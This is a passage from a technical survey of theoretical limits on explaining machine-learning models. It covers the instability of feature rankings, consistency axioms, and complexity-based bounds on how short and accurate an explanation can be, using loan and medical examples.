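models. If the gap is half the standard deviation, 11 models are enough. For the two measures of tumour size, the gap is only about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula asks for 120. With averages of 25 models, the pair still had a reversal rate of 29.8%. The reported rate drops to zero at M = 50, but the experiment had only 50 models in total. There is only one way to average 50 distinct models out of 50, which would explain why no reversals appeared.

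If two features are exactly symmetric, the gap is zero. Their averages get closer together but keep switching order however many models are added, so the method has to report a tie. Caraker and colleagues treat two features as tied if the average difference between them isn't statistically significant, but this test can't establish that the features are equally important. With five models, it will treat many features that really differ as tied, and with thousands, it will separate features whose difference is too small to matter. It would make more sense to decide in advance how large a difference is worth reporting.

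Training M models takes M times as long as training one, and explaining each model adds more time. For small boosted-tree models, the total may be minutes. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and training more only for pairs of features whose ranking is in doubt, which they estimate would take about 12 models on average. Training a very large neural network even five times would rarely be practical.

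The full DASH procedure trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the inaccurate ones and averages up to 30 that use the features in different ways. In the first-mover paper, Caraker and colleagues compare this with retraining under different random seeds. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, both methods had a stability score of about 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the best single model. On the breast cancer data, the scores were 0.93 for DASH, 0.86 for retraining and 0.38 for the best single model. Most of the benefit comes from averaging independent models, however one selects them.

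An averaged explanation also describes the training procedure rather than the deployed model. Suppose a bank's model relies on income alone, but about half of its retrained versions rely on the ratio of debt to income. A refusal letter listing both factors would stay consistent across retrainings, but it would misdescribe the model used to refuse the applicant.

The bank could avoid this by deploying the average of all the models. SHAP is linear in the model, so the averaged model's attributions equal the average of the separate models' attributions. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) credits this result to earlier work. The equality holds for one applicant's signed attributions, but not for averages of absolute values like those in the rankings above.

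### Reporting only what every good model agrees on

Laberge and colleagues object that an average still suggests an order where the evidence doesn't support one. They trained five neural networks on artificial data in which features x₁ and x₂ had perfectly symmetric roles, then explained an input at which the two had equal values. Four networks ranked x₂ above x₁, but the fifth, which had the second-lowest test error, ranked x₁ higher. The averaged model gave x₂ an attribution of 4.65 and x₁ an attribution of 3.90, which makes x₂ look clearly more important.

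Their alternative is to collect all models whose error is below some tolerance and report only the comparisons that hold for every model. In this example, x₁ and x₂ both matter more than x₃ in all five networks, so the explanation includes those two comparisons and leaves x₁ and x₂ unranked relative to each other. Such a partial ranking satisfies the weaker version of fidelity for every model in the collection. Laberge and colleagues prove that any order shared by all the models also appears in the averaged ranking, so the partial ranking is more cautious than averaging.

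The tolerance is hard to choose. A higher one admits more models, and a single model that contradicts a comparison is enough to remove it. In a study of house prices, Laberge and colleagues chose the tolerance so that raising it slightly would remove few of the reported comparisons. The models it admitted predicted prices from $40,000 to $83,000 for the cheapest house, which had sold for $52,000. The lack of a garage lowered the prediction in some of these models but not in others, so the explanation left the garage out.

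The method finds where equally good models agree on feature rankings by optimising over the whole set of them, without training each one. It works for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests. For neural networks, researchers have to train a sample of models, and the sample may miss a model with a different ranking.

### Importance for one person and for everyone

Harel and colleagues require two other kinds of agreement. The first is between a feature's local importance, for one person, and its global importance, for the whole population. Let ν(x, S) be the value of knowing the features in S when predicting the outcome for person x. The global value of S must be the average of ν(x, S) over all people, and each feature's global importance must be the average of its local importance.

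They combine this with the axioms behind MCI, a score from *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* that is meant to stop related features from diluting each other's importance. The axioms require that a feature's importance be at least what it adds to all the other features together, that deleting other features never raise it, and that the score be the smallest one with these two properties. The only score that satisfies all three is the largest contribution the feature makes to any set:

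MCI(f) = max over S of [ν(S ∪ {f}) − ν(S)].

The conflict arises because a maximum is not linear. Here is an example with two patients and two genes, adapted from the one Harel and colleagues use:

| Genes known | Value for patient 1 | Value for patient 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

For patient 1, gene A adds nothing by itself but adds 1 to gene B. For patient 2, it adds 1 by itself and nothing to gene B. Its local importance is therefore 1 for both patients, and the average is 1. In the last column, however, gene A adds only 0.5 in either case, so its global importance is 0.5. (Harel and colleagues misprint some of the numbers in their version, but the contradiction survives the correction.)

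The result also holds when the local and global scores use different formulas, as long as any pattern of values found in a population could also occur in a population of one.

Shapley values avoid this conflict because they are linear in ν, but they bring back the dilution that MCI was meant to prevent. One could instead define global importance as the average of the local MCI scores. This satisfies the first two MCI axioms and violates only the third, since the average of the maxima can exceed the maximum of the averages. The third axiom mainly singles out one score, so giving it up seems a small loss.

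### Importance in the data and in the model

Researchers often train a model to learn about the world. Harel and colleagues therefore propose that if a model predicts the data perfectly, each feature should have the same importance in the model as in the data. They prove that this requirement is incompatible with two properties of SHAP unless the features have no value. These properties are the dummy axiom and what they call triviality, which requires that if a set of features has any value, at least one feature in it has nonzero importance.

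The proof uses the earlier example of height in centimetres and inches. Suppose height alone determines the outcome. One perfect model uses only centimetres and another uses only inches, so by the dummy axiom the unused feature has zero importance in each model. The importance of each feature in the data has to match its importance in both models, so it is zero for both features. By triviality, height then has no value, which contradicts the assumption that it determines the outcome.

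The rankings disagree because of the dummy axiom, which gives zero importance to any feature a model ignores. We can only tell that the first model ignores inches by changing the inches alone, which creates an impossible person who is 180 centimetres and 60 inches tall. For real people, the two models always make the same predictions.

Conditional SHAP, which violates the dummy axiom, avoids the contradiction by splitting the credit equally between centimetres and inches for both models.

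When features are similar but not identical, conditional SHAP reduces the disagreement between models but doesn't remove it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome depends equally on both. The models 2x₁ and 2x₂ are then equally accurate. At an input where both features equal 1, SHAP with a random baseline gives (2, 0) for the first model and (0, 2) for the second. Conditional SHAP gives (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). The ranking still reverses, but the gap between the two features' scores shrinks from 2 to 0.2.

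Caraker and colleagues likewise argue that their theorem still applies to conditional SHAP when two features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles. Their experiments provide only weak evidence for this, partly because, as they acknowledge, the software they used doesn't compute conditional SHAP exactly. They also report inconsistent results for features with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, with a reversal rate of 48% in one table and zero in another.

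Even importance scores that match the data can mislead a researcher about causes. Harel and colleagues imagine a cancer study that doesn't record who smokes. Smokers chew more gum, and doctors recommend gum for earaches. Earaches are unrelated to cancer, so on their own they get zero importance. Once the study also records gum chewing, earaches become important, because someone who chews gum without an earache is more likely to smoke.

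## How short can an explanation be if it matches the model exactly?

Suppose a bank's model uses ten yes-or-no features to approve or refuse applicants. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of applicant, and the model could approve or refuse each kind independently, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ texts of at most 100 bits, and each text can exactly describe only one model, so fewer than one model in 2⁹²³ has an exact explanation that short. Even with a limit of 1,000 bits, fewer than one model in eight million has an exact explanation. Listing the decision for every kind of applicant takes 1,024 bits, and almost no model has an exact explanation much shorter than that.

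This argument applies to formulas, decision trees and English sentences. Requiring a particular form adds further limits, which the next section covers. However, the argument concerns almost all possible models, and banks don't choose models at random. "Approve if income is high and debts are low" exactly describes one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ models in a few words. To find out whether a particular model has a short explanation, we need a measure of that model's complexity.

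### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string that repeats "01" a million times has two million characters but low complexity, because a one-line loop can print it. Kolmogorov, Solomonoff and Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. For a model f, the complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f(x) for every input x.

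The measure depends on the programming language. As *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes, an object has trivially low complexity in a language with a built-in command for it. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes every object's complexity by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A bigger practical problem is that no algorithm can compute K. Finding a short program for a model shows that the model is simple, but there is no general way to show that a short program doesn't exist.

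### Rao's bounds on length and error

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a second function g that approximates the model f, and counts g as interpretable if K(g), the length of the shortest program that computes g, is below some threshold. The main result, the complexity gap theorem, is that any g sufficiently simpler than f must differ from f on at least one input. If g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g.

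A single disagreement among billions of inputs would hardly matter, so the size of the error is more important. Rao gives several bounds on this size, but some need correcting.

In general, the worst error is at least the smallest gap between f(x) and any other possible output. For yes-or-no decisions, this means only that the explanation gets at least one decision wrong. For a score that can take any value between 0 and 1, the smallest gap is zero, so the bound is trivial.

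Rao's argument shows that an explanation of a random yes-or-no function is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs if its length is at most about 18% of the full list of outputs. Rao claims the same for any explanation slightly shorter than the full list, which is too strong. An explanation could list the outputs for 80% of the inputs and give "no" for the rest. It would be wrong on about half of the rest, or about 10% of all inputs.

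Most models are less erratic than this. If the output changes by at most L per unit change in the input, one can explain the model by dividing the input space into a grid and listing one output per cell. For L = 1, features between 0 and 1, and a permitted error of 0.1, two features need 64 cells and ten need about a trillion. Rao concludes that the complexity of explanations grows exponentially with the number of features, but this is true only of the grid, and some models have shorter explanations. For example, f(x) = x₁ has a one-line explanation however many other features there are. Rao also states a lower bound for every function of this kind, which can't be right, since a constant function has a short explanation with no error.

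A counting argument gives a correct version for the hardest models. Dividing each of the ten features into four intervals gives 4¹⁰ cells, about a million. A model's output can have either a bump or a dip of size 0.125 at the centre of each cell, so there are about 2 to the power of a million such models. No single explanation can be accurate to within 0.1 for two of them, because any two differ by 0.25 at the centre of some cell. Some of these models therefore need explanations of about a million bits.

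The requirement is weaker if the explanation only has to be accurate for inputs that occur in practice. If the data lie on a ten-dimensional surface inside a space of 1,000 dimensions, Rao shows that the exponent in the grid argument falls from 1,000 to 10. An explanation can even be simpler than the model and have an average error of zero, if it is wrong only about applicants who never occur. (Rao's claim that this is impossible is a mistake.)

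Explaining the model near a single input is even easier. Rao claims that the length of such an explanation grows only logarithmically with the radius of the neighbourhood, but the proof works only when the radius is at most the permitted error divided by L. The output in a neighbourhood that small always stays within the permitted error of f(x), so the explanation can be the single number f(x). That would not help an applicant decide whether to raise their income or pay off debts.

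### The claim about regulation

Rao also argues that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error all at once. The argument assumes that unrestricted models can be arbitrarily complex, while people can only understand explanations up to some fixed complexity. It also requires that the error of a simple explanation grows as the model becomes more complex, and Rao's general bound doesn't show that it does.

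For example, suppose a bank scores applicants on many features with a simple formula, then adds or subtracts 0.001 for each combination of features according to a coin toss. The resulting model is very complex, because describing it exactly requires a record of every toss. Yet the simple formula is never off by more than 0.001, an error most people would call negligible.

The claim does hold if "unrestricted" means that developers may use any function, because some functions are close to random. A regulator therefore can't expect a short and accurate explanation of every possible model, but may still be able to require one for the models that banks and hospitals use. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act asks for systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Rao suggests that the article may make contradictory demands of complex models, but that level of transparency doesn't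 require an explanation with zero error.

These problems don't undermine Rao's practical advice that a rule about explanations should specify how complex they may be, how much error is tolerable, and which inputs matter for the purpose at hand.

### Adding the model's performance

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) ask whether an AI system that performs well in a complex environment can have an explanation that is both exact and interpretable. In slides for a talk, they describe three trivial cases that the question has to exclude. A chatbot that always replies "I am an AI" has a short, exact explanation but is useless. A chatbot whose task is to repeat the user's prompt can do so perfectly, but the task is too simple to be interesting. A developer can explain any chatbot exactly by handing over its code and weights, but that explanation isn't interpretable.

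Suzuki and Wang use length to rule out the last case. An adult reading English day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year, while a small language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even at 4 bits per parameter. They claim that an explanation must be short to be interpretable, but not that every short explanation is interpretable.

Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the AI gives output y for input x. The environment supplies inputs paired with true outputs. The four conditions then become:

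- *Environment complexity* is the average of C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces the true output y when given x. (C is a version of Kolmogorov complexity that differs slightly from K.)
- *Performance* is the average of −log₂ Q(y | x), the log perplexity. It is 0 if the AI is certain of the true output and 3 bits if the AI gives it a probability of 1/8, so lower is better.
- *Exact fidelity* means that a fixed program, the interpreter, can calculate the AI's output probabilities from the explanation to any precision.
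- *Length* is the number of bits, ℓ, in the explanation of the AI's behaviour at x.

Suzuki and Wang prove that

−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) − c,

where the constant c doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output. The same inequality holds for the averages over the environment.

The proof turns the explanation into a program for the true output. An exact explanation gives the probability of every possible output at x, so a standard coding method can assign shorter codewords to likelier outputs. The codeword for y has about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoding program together produce y from x, so their total length can't be less than C(y | x). The term 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) counts the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the codeword begins.

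For example, suppose the true answer to a question is a string of 1,000 bits with no pattern, and the AI gives it a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The codeword supplies about 50 bits, so an exact explanation needs at least about 930 bits, minus the constant.

### Why not measure the complexity of the true distribution?

C(P), the complexity of the rule P that gives the true probability of each output for each input, might seem a more natural measure of the environment, but it doesn't rule out short explanations for nearly perfect AIs. Suzuki and Wang show that an AI with an exact explanation much shorter than C(P) can come as close to perfect performance as anyone likes, although it can't be perfect because it can't match P.

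The argument starts with a simple distribution and moves a tiny amount of probability from one output to another that is enormously complex. Anyone with a program for the new distribution could find the complex output by comparing the new probabilities with the old ones, so the new distribution must be about as complex as that output. Yet an AI that uses the old distribution has a short explanation and performs almost as well. The complexity of a distribution, C(P), can therefore be huge because of a detail that hardly affects an AI's performance.

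### When does the inequality require a long explanation?

Random outputs have high complexity, but an AI that predicts them as well as possible can be easy to explain. Suppose every true output is a fresh series of 1,000 coin tosses. The average complexity is about 1,000 bits, and the best possible AI gives every series the same probability. "All series are equally likely" is a short and exact explanation of that AI. The inequality still holds, because the AI's log perplexity is also 1,000 bits. So the four conditions conflict only if good performance means low log perplexity in absolute terms, rather than the lowest achievable.

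More generally, the average log perplexity can't fall below the entropy of the outputs, a measure of how unpredictable they are. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that the average complexity exceeds the entropy by at most the complexity of the distribution, up to a constant. The two are therefore close for simple distributions, but *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that they can be far apart for complex ones. For an AI that matches its environment perfectly, the inequality can require a long explanation only if C(P) is large, but a large C(P) isn't sufficient, as the tiny shift of probability shows.

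Suzuki and Wang prove that the gap between complexity and entropy can be arbitrarily large, using an environment with a single fixed answer that has no pattern. They acknowledge that computing the complexity of a real environment is practically impossible. They infer that language is complex in this sense from the fact that programs generated text poorly until large language models arrived. The conclusion is plausible, because answering questions about the world takes many unrelated facts.

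The length of the output also limits how long an explanation the inequality can require. A program can contain y itself, so C(y | x) is never much greater than the length of y. For one yes-or-no loan decision, the inequality requires almost nothing. For a 500-word chatbot answer, it never requires an explanation much longer than 500 words, which anyone could read.

Exact explanations have to be unreadable only when they cover many inputs at once. We can treat a list of all 1,024 kinds of applicant as one input and the list of decisions as one output. If the decisions have no pattern and the model always gets them right, the inequality requires an explanation of about 1,024 bits, the same as the counting argument. An exact explanation of everything a chatbot would reply has to include the unrelated facts in its replies. Suzuki and Wang note that the output can also include a network's internal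 states, so the inequality applies to exact explanations of those too.

### Approximate and partial explanations

Suzuki and Wang leave inexact explanations for future work, but their inequality already restricts some of them. It holds for any environment, including one in which the "true" outputs are the AI's own. If we treat a short explanation as a small model in that environment, its log perplexity measures how badly it predicts the AI. When the AI's outputs are complex enough, a short explanation has to predict them badly, however well the AI performs.

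The conflict can disappear if the explanation only has to predict one aspect of the output. A simple rule may predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request, even if no simple rule predicts the wording of its replies. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application, and that AI governance should assume explanations are never completely faithful. Partial explanations suit a loan applicant with a particular question better than an auditor looking for unexpected behaviour, who doesn't know in advance which parts matter.

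A model can also be simpler than its size suggests, because the number of parameters sets only an upper limit on complexity and neural networks contain a lot of redundancy. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) studies how far a trained network can be compressed before its loss, a measure of its errors, rises by more than a chosen tolerance. It relates this to the network's degeneracy, which is roughly how freely the weights can change without affecting the loss. This compression preserves average performance but not every output, so the compressed network is only an approximate explanation of the original, and it may be no easier to read.

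### What the reader already knows

The constant c in Suzuki and Wang's inequality depends on the interpreter, the program that turns an explanation into predictions. If the interpreter contains complete copies of ten chatbots, "number seven" is an exact explanation of one of them. The inequality still holds, but only because c is now billions of bits, and with c that large, the inequality allows a short explanation.

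Human readers also bring a great deal of knowledge to an explanation. A cardiologist can learn more from three words of jargon than a layperson can from a page. The inequality is informative only if what the AI has learned is much more complex than what the interpreter already contains. This assumption is reasonable when the interpreter is a small, fixed program, but less clearly so when it is an expert who knows the same facts as the AI.

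### Is a short explanation an understandable one?

One objection is that people can understand a long explanation if it is regular. Suzuki and Wang reply that a regular explanation can always be shortened, like the repeated "01", so a proof that no short explanation exists also rules out long regular ones. However, people also use long texts that they can't compress or memorise, such as encyclopedias, because they can look up one fact without reading the rest. An exact explanation of a model could work the same way if it had a good index and each question required only a few pages.

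A short explanation can also be impossible to follow. A program of a few lines may take billions of steps to run, and reading it may give no idea of the result. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation. Their theorem still holds, because it needs shortness only as a necessary condition, but someone who searches for the shortest explanation may not find the clearest one.

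*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) describes the link between compression and interpretability as a conjecture that researchers usually leave implicit. The paper's formal results don't assume it. A code that gives longer descriptions to things that are harder to interpret can make the link hold, but designing one requires knowing which things are harder to interpret.

Researchers must also choose what to describe briefly. Sparse dictionary methods look for short descriptions of a network's internal activity, while *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) looks for short descriptions of the parameters that matter each time the network runs. The paper acknowledges that this is only a proxy for its real aim, a short description of the computation that turns inputs into outputs. A network could use few parameters on an input and still combine them in a complicated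 way.

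## Can an explanation of a simple form fit a complicated model?

In the previous section, an explanation could be any program or text. Most explainers return only an attribution, which users read as a sum. This form can fail even when the model is very easy to describe.

### Parity

Suppose n switches control one light, and flipping any switch changes whether the light is on. Write xᵢ = 1 if switch i is up and −1 if it is down, and let the output be 1 for on and −1 for off. The light then follows the product

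f(x) = x₁x₂ ⋯ xₙ,

which mathematicians call parity, because the light is on exactly when an even number of switches are down.

That rule fits in one sentence, but an additive explanation g(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ) captures none of it. Suppose there are at least two switches and all 2ⁿ settings are equally likely. Pair each setting with the one that differs only in switch 2. Within each pair, g₁ stays the same while f changes sign, so the two products f · g₁ cancel. The same argument works for every other part of g, using a different switch for the pairing, so g has no correlation with f. The average squared error is therefore

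E[(f − g)²] = 1 + E[g²],

which is smallest when g is zero everywhere. Larger coefficients only increase the error. Interactions don't help either unless they involve every switch, because the pairing works for any term that leaves one out. With ten switches, an explanation could include every interaction of up to nine of them and still do no better than zero.

The result depends on the inputs being uniform. If the second of two switches is up 95% of the time, the light follows the first switch 95% of the time, and "the first switch controls the light" is a good explanation. The result also concerns the additive score itself, and applying a cut-off to that score can recover part of the fit. For example, the rule "on if x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive" gets three of the four switch settings right.

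### One explanation for every version of an input

At any single setting, an additive explanation of the light can be exact, as long as it may change when the setting changes. Zhang and co-authors studied what happens if it may not. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, consider methods such as SHAP and LIME that explain an input by removing some of its features and rerunning the model. With n features there are 2ⁿ versions of the input, from everything kept to everything removed. The explanation of a version x is a function g, and there are three demands:

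- *Interpretability*: g belongs to a chosen class of readable functions, such as additive ones.
- *Consistency*: g is the same function for every version.
- *Efficiency*: g(x) = f(x) for the version that the user asks about. For an additive g, this is completeness.

In their example, an AI system recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient and explains the dose by giving three test results the weights 1, 1 and 2. The doctor asks what it would recommend without the third result, expecting about 2 units. The system recommends 3 units and gives the other two results weights of 1.5 each. The weights add up to the recommended dose both times, but neither explanation predicts the dose in the other case.

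Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can meet all three demands for every model unless every model is already readable. If g is the same for every version and matches the model on each, then g equals f, so g is in the readable class only if f is. Any two of the demands can be met together. SHAP is efficient and readable but not consistent, the original network is consistent and efficient but not readable, and a single additive function fitted to all the versions is consistent and readable but not efficient.

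The proof relies only on the fact that a function outside a class does not equal any function in it, and uses nothing about removing features. The theorem is useful mainly because it raises the question of how much an explanation loses when it doesn't match the model's outputs exactly.

Zhang and colleagues answer with a weaker demand that they call truthfulness. Any function of n features coded as 1 and −1 is a weighted sum of 2ⁿ products, one for each set of features. (This is its Fourier expansion.) The user decides which products are readable, and a truthful explanation has exactly the model's coefficients on those. In this coding, with zᵢ = 1 where xᵢ was 1 and zᵢ = −1 where it was 0, the loan model is

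f = 0.35 + 0.25z₁ + 0.2z₂ + 0.1z₁z₂.

If only single features are readable, the truthful explanation drops the last term, so it is wrong by 0.1 for every kind of applicant. It gives an applicant with high income and heavy debts a score of 0.4, enough for approval, but the model's score is 0.3, which leads to a refusal.

The error affects everyone because of a general bound. Zhang and colleagues prove that the share of inputs on which f and g differ, multiplied by the number of coefficients in which they differ, is at least 1. An explanation with exactly one wrong coefficient is therefore wrong on every input, and an explanation that is wrong on only one input must have every coefficient wrong.

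A truthful explanation is described as true, though perhaps not the whole truth. For parity, it may leave out everything about how the output depends on the switches. Parity's additive coefficients are all zero, so "no switch has any effect" is perfectly truthful by this definition. Adding the n-way product to the readable terms makes the explanation exact, but this requires knowing which product to add.

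### Paying for a better fit

Another option is to relax consistency and allow several explanations, each for its own region. In the loan model, low debts are worth 0.6 to applicants with high incomes and 0.2 to everyone else, and both statements are exact. Zhang and colleagues prove that the explanations' total error plus their total deviation from their own average is at least the error of the best single explanation. (One step of the published proof treats a sum of errors over regions as equal to the error over the whole space, which is wrong, but the bound survives.)

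Their algorithm, Harmonica, runs the model on random versions of the input and fits the coefficients of the readable products, with a penalty that pushes many of them to zero. A variant fits a separate explanation around each of several anchor points. They tested both on film reviews and on ImageNet photographs cut into 16 patches. With nine anchors, the variant's error on the photographs was 31.8 times lower than that of integrated gradients.

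This comparison is less impressive than it looks. It covered only the 17 versions of each photograph with at most one patch removed. Integrated gradients explains these with 16 numbers. An explanation with all single patches and pairs of patches has up to 137 coefficients, so nine such explanations have far more coefficients than there are outputs to match.

A second test measured how far each method was from the true coefficients on all products of up to three patches or sentences:

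| Method | Film reviews | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonica, up to triples | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Harmonica, up to pairs | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| SHAP | 1.39 | 2.02 |
| LIME | 5.34 | 0.74 |
| Shapley Taylor (pairs) | 7.01 | 0.47 |
| Faith-SHAP (pairs) | 15.53 | 0.43 |

The last two methods extend Shapley values to interactions. Zhang and colleagues report that Harmonica beat all the other methods, but on photographs its version with pairs did worse than both Shapley extensions. Only the version with triples did best on both datasets, and it can use up to 697 coefficients for photographs.

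### Every explainer has its own neighbourhood

If a simple explanation can't fit everywhere, it has to fit somewhere in particular. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular explainers all fit a linear model to f around the input. They differ in how they alter the input and in what the linear model has to match:

| Explainer | How it alters the input | What it matches |
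|---|---|---|
| Gradient | adds vanishingly small noise | slope |
| SmoothGrad | adds random noise | slope |
| C-LIME (LIME for continuous features) | adds random noise | output |
| Gradient × input | scales the whole input by a factor near 1 | slope |
| Integrated gradients | scales the whole input by a factor from 0 to 1 | slope |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | remove random sets of features, weighted differently | output |
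| Occlusion | treats one feature at a time | output |

Not every method fits this scheme. Grad-CAM and FullGrad, for example, fall outside it.

Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any readable function can achieve over the whole input space. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in some other neighbourhood. To prove this, they take the input where the explanation's error is largest and build a neighbourhood around it. By the definition of d, the error at that input is at least d.

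If we let x₁ and x₂ take any value from −1 to 1 in the example of the light with two switches, the gradient at (1, 1) gives the explanation g = x₁ + x₂ − 1. This is very accurate near (1, 1). At (0.9, 0.9), g is 0.80 and the true value is 0.81. At the opposite corner, (−1, −1), g is −3 and the true value is 1, an error of 4. Here d is 1, because every linear function has an error of at least 1 at one or more of the four corners.

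The theorem doesn't show that any two sensible neighbourhoods conflict, because the bad neighbourhood may lie far from the input, among cases nobody asked about. The theorem also rules nothing out when f is itself readable, since d is then zero and a single explanation can be right everywhere.

Han and colleagues use this exception to choose between methods, recommending explainers that return the model itself when the model is readable. For f(x) = 3x at x = 2, the gradient returns 3 and so recovers the model, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline returns 6. They suggest leaving out the multiplication by the input. Integrated gradients then also returns 3, but it no longer satisfies completeness. Since 6 correctly measures how much the feature contributed, the recommendation favours users who want slopes over users who want shares of a total.

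Experiments on life-expectancy data from the World Health Organization fit the theory. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method rated least important and checked how little a neural network's output changed. When they set those features to zero, the methods that remove features or scale the input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. So this kind of test partly measures whether the test and the explanation method use the same neighbourhood.

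Practitioners often run into the resulting disagreements. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed reported encountering conflicting explanations in their daily work. In 86% of the responses to a user study, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

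### Explanations that fit but rule nothing out

A good fit near one input doesn't guarantee that the user learns anything about other inputs. The test of informativeness from section three asks whether an explanation excludes anything that the prediction alone allowed. Günther and colleagues apply it to rules and counterfactuals as well as to gradients and SHAP:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
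|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials | functions with limited slope and curvature; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Rule with exceptions | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Rule without exceptions | – | trees of any depth |
| Some input with the other decision | trees of any depth; continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
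| Nearest input with the other decision | – | trees of any depth; continuous functions |

Gradients can be misleading even for a function that is almost linear. The function f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) stays within 0.001 of the line x, so a linear explanation fits it almost perfectly. But its slope swings between −9 and 11, so the trend can't be inferred from the gradient at one point. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for linear functions with wiggles of this kind, however small. The problem here is the gradient, since a line fitted to the outputs over a wider range would work.

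The rules in the table are "anchors", such as "income above 60,000 and low debts". An anchor's precision is the share of people fitting the rule who get the same decision as the applicant. Even with a precision of 95%, a deep enough tree could give a different decision to any finite sample of people who fit the rule. So the anchor can't rule out any pattern of decisions in such a sample with certainty.

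This makes anchors sound worse than they are. A new person drawn at random from those who fit the rule has a 95% chance of getting the same decision from the bank, whatever the model looks like. The test doesn't account for that guarantee, but most users would be glad to have it.

A counterfactual guarantees a region of identical decisions around an applicant only if it is the nearest one. If the nearest applicant with a different decision is 3,000 away in income, everyone closer than that gets the same decision. Günther and colleagues point out that the software in use searches for counterfactuals by heuristics, with no guarantee of finding the nearest one.

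The paper's original title, *Informative Post-hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, is too strong because perfect anchors and nearest counterfactuals are informative even for arbitrarily deep trees. Both give the user a whole region in which the decision is known.

The other types of explanation can be fixed by limiting the models and telling the user about the limit. Suppose the bank reveals that a counterfactual applicant scores 0.6, that the cut-off is 0.4, and that the score changes by at most 0.1 per thousand of income. Then anyone who differs from that applicant only in income, by up to 2,000, is also approved. For gradients, it is enough to guarantee that the slope is stable around the applicant's own data.

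### From single features to groups

Additive explanations fail on parity because they have no term for interactions between features. A natural response is to score groups of features as well. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that do this by design. These networks make a prediction by adding up scores for each feature or group, so the explanation is part of the model.

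They measure how well the scores αᵢ account for a target function f\* when someone starts from an empty input and inserts a set S of features:

insertion error = | f\*(x_S) − f\*(0) − Σ αᵢ |,

where x_S keeps the features in S and sets the others to zero, and the sum covers all features or groups that lie inside S. The deletion error does the same for removing features from the full input. Adding up these errors over all sets S gives a total.

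Take f\* = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ with all three features equal to 1. If we score single features, the smallest possible total error is 2, which the scores (0, 1, 0) achieve. They are off by 1 for inserting x₂ alone, which leaves f\* unchanged, and by 1 for inserting all three features, which raises f\* by 2. Scoring the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} at 1 each instead gives the right answer for every insertion.

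You et al. prove a lower bound on the total insertion error for functions like this one, with two products that share a third of the features. They prove a similar bound on the deletion error for a single product. The error disappears when the explanation uses groups of features, because a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups. Single features fail because the features interact. You et al. blame correlation between features instead, but the distribution of the data doesn't appear in their theorems.

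They also computed the bounds for increasing numbers of features. The totals grow exponentially, and they conclude from this that single-feature scores are fundamentally unable to model high-dimensional data. The growth is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of sets S also grows exponentially. With 30 features, a score of zero for every feature has a total insertion error of 2,048, spread over about a billion sets. The average error is about two millionths, since a randomly chosen set almost never contains all the features in either product.

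The deletion error behaves similarly. For a product of ten features, giving each a score of 0.2 produces a total error of about 250 and an average error of 0.25. For 20 features with scores of 0.1, the total rises to about 185,000 but the average falls to 0.18. For parity, however, the average error of an additive explanation never falls as the number of switches grows.

Any function of yes-or-no features is a polynomial, so the theorem about groups covers every such model, but the number of groups, m, may be enormous. For example, if we write up and down as 0 and 1, parity with ten switches has 1,023 terms besides the constant.

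In practice, You and colleagues limit the number of groups to 20. Their system, Sum-of-Parts, learns to select groups that each contain a fifth of the input, runs an existing network on each group separately, and adds the results using learned weights, many of which are zero. It outperformed earlier self-attributing networks on image and text tasks. The final sum is easy to follow, but each group's score still comes from an ordinary, unexplained network.

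### Interactions and disagreement

Grouping features can also reduce disagreement between explainers. Laberge and Ahmad (2026) prove in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* that explainers and fidelity metrics disagree because of interactions between groups of features. Without such interactions, a single explanation is optimal on all the metrics they consider.

The loan model shows why. For the approved applicant and a zero baseline, the explainers agree that income alone adds 0.3 and low debts alone add 0.2. They differ only in what they do with the interaction of 0.4:

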